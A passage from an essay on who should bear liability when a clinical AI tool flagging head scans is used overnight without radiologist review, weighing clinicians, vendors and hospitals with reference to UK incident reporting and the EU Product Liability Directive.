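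Manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale, and the college expects departments to check that they do. It also asks staff to report adverse incidents to the national regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, rather than rely on the vendor to do so. The definition of an adverse incident includes events that almost caused an injury. British staff should therefore report a near miss at 02:30, such as a patient stopped at the door when a radiologist rang about his scan, although a US hospital could leave it out.

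### Who should answer for it?

The argument for holding clinicians responsible is that they make the decision about the patient. A doctor quoted in Medical Republic's *How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare* compares clinical AI to a driver-assistance system in a car, where the driver remains legally responsible. Personal responsibility gives doctors a reason to stay alert, and a rule that let them blame the software would weaken that reason.

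Unlike a driver, who is at least in the car, the radiologist responsible for the overnight scans is asleep, and the emergency physician cannot judge the images. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, on software that writes clinical notes, warns against confusing formal responsibility with effective oversight, since clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully write and for omissions they cannot easily see. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* concludes that an organisation should not make clinicians accountable without giving them the means to exercise that accountability.

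*Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, suggests that clinicians can hardly be held responsible for a defect in the AI unless they can see how confident it is in its recommendation. Showing a confidence score would help less than this implies, because most of the bleeds that the Siemens prototype missed did not have a low score.

The vendor is better placed to bear liability for errors that follow from the design. It knows which users it tested the product with, it can build in limits for every customer at once, and it can foresee that a lone doctor will look at the flags. The EU's new Product Liability Directive reflects this reasoning. It covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and makes reasonably foreseeable use a factor in whether a product is defective. But the vendor cannot see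 the hospital's rota. If it were liable for harm on every unsupervised night, it would probably write broader disclaimers, and the existing ones already contradict some products' claims.

The hospital has the most control over how the tool is used. It decides who works at night, where the flags appear, whether the radiologist is phoned and whether the tool stays on. It can also collect the times that show whether staff wait for a reading, which neither the vendor nor a single doctor can do. The hospital should therefore carry most of the responsibility when the tool is used without the usual reviewer.

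This has two difficulties. A small hospital may not have been told that the vendor's safety case depended on scans being read promptly. Its share of liability should shrink if it asked and the vendor withheld the answer. Liability may also discourage a hospital from measuring its unreviewed actions, since the table showing that 30% went unreviewed after midnight could later help a patient's lawyer. Protection for internal safety reviews reduces that fear, but it should not extend to the basic record of when a scan arrived, who read it and when the patient went home.

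The division of responsibility can change with the facts of the case. If the hospital had a radiologist ready to answer, had trained the emergency physician to ring about every head scan, and had checked that doctors did, a physician who discharged a patient without ringing would bear much more of the blame. If the vendor had installed the emergency department's screen and advertised it for hospitals without overnight radiologists, much of the responsibility would shift to the vendor.
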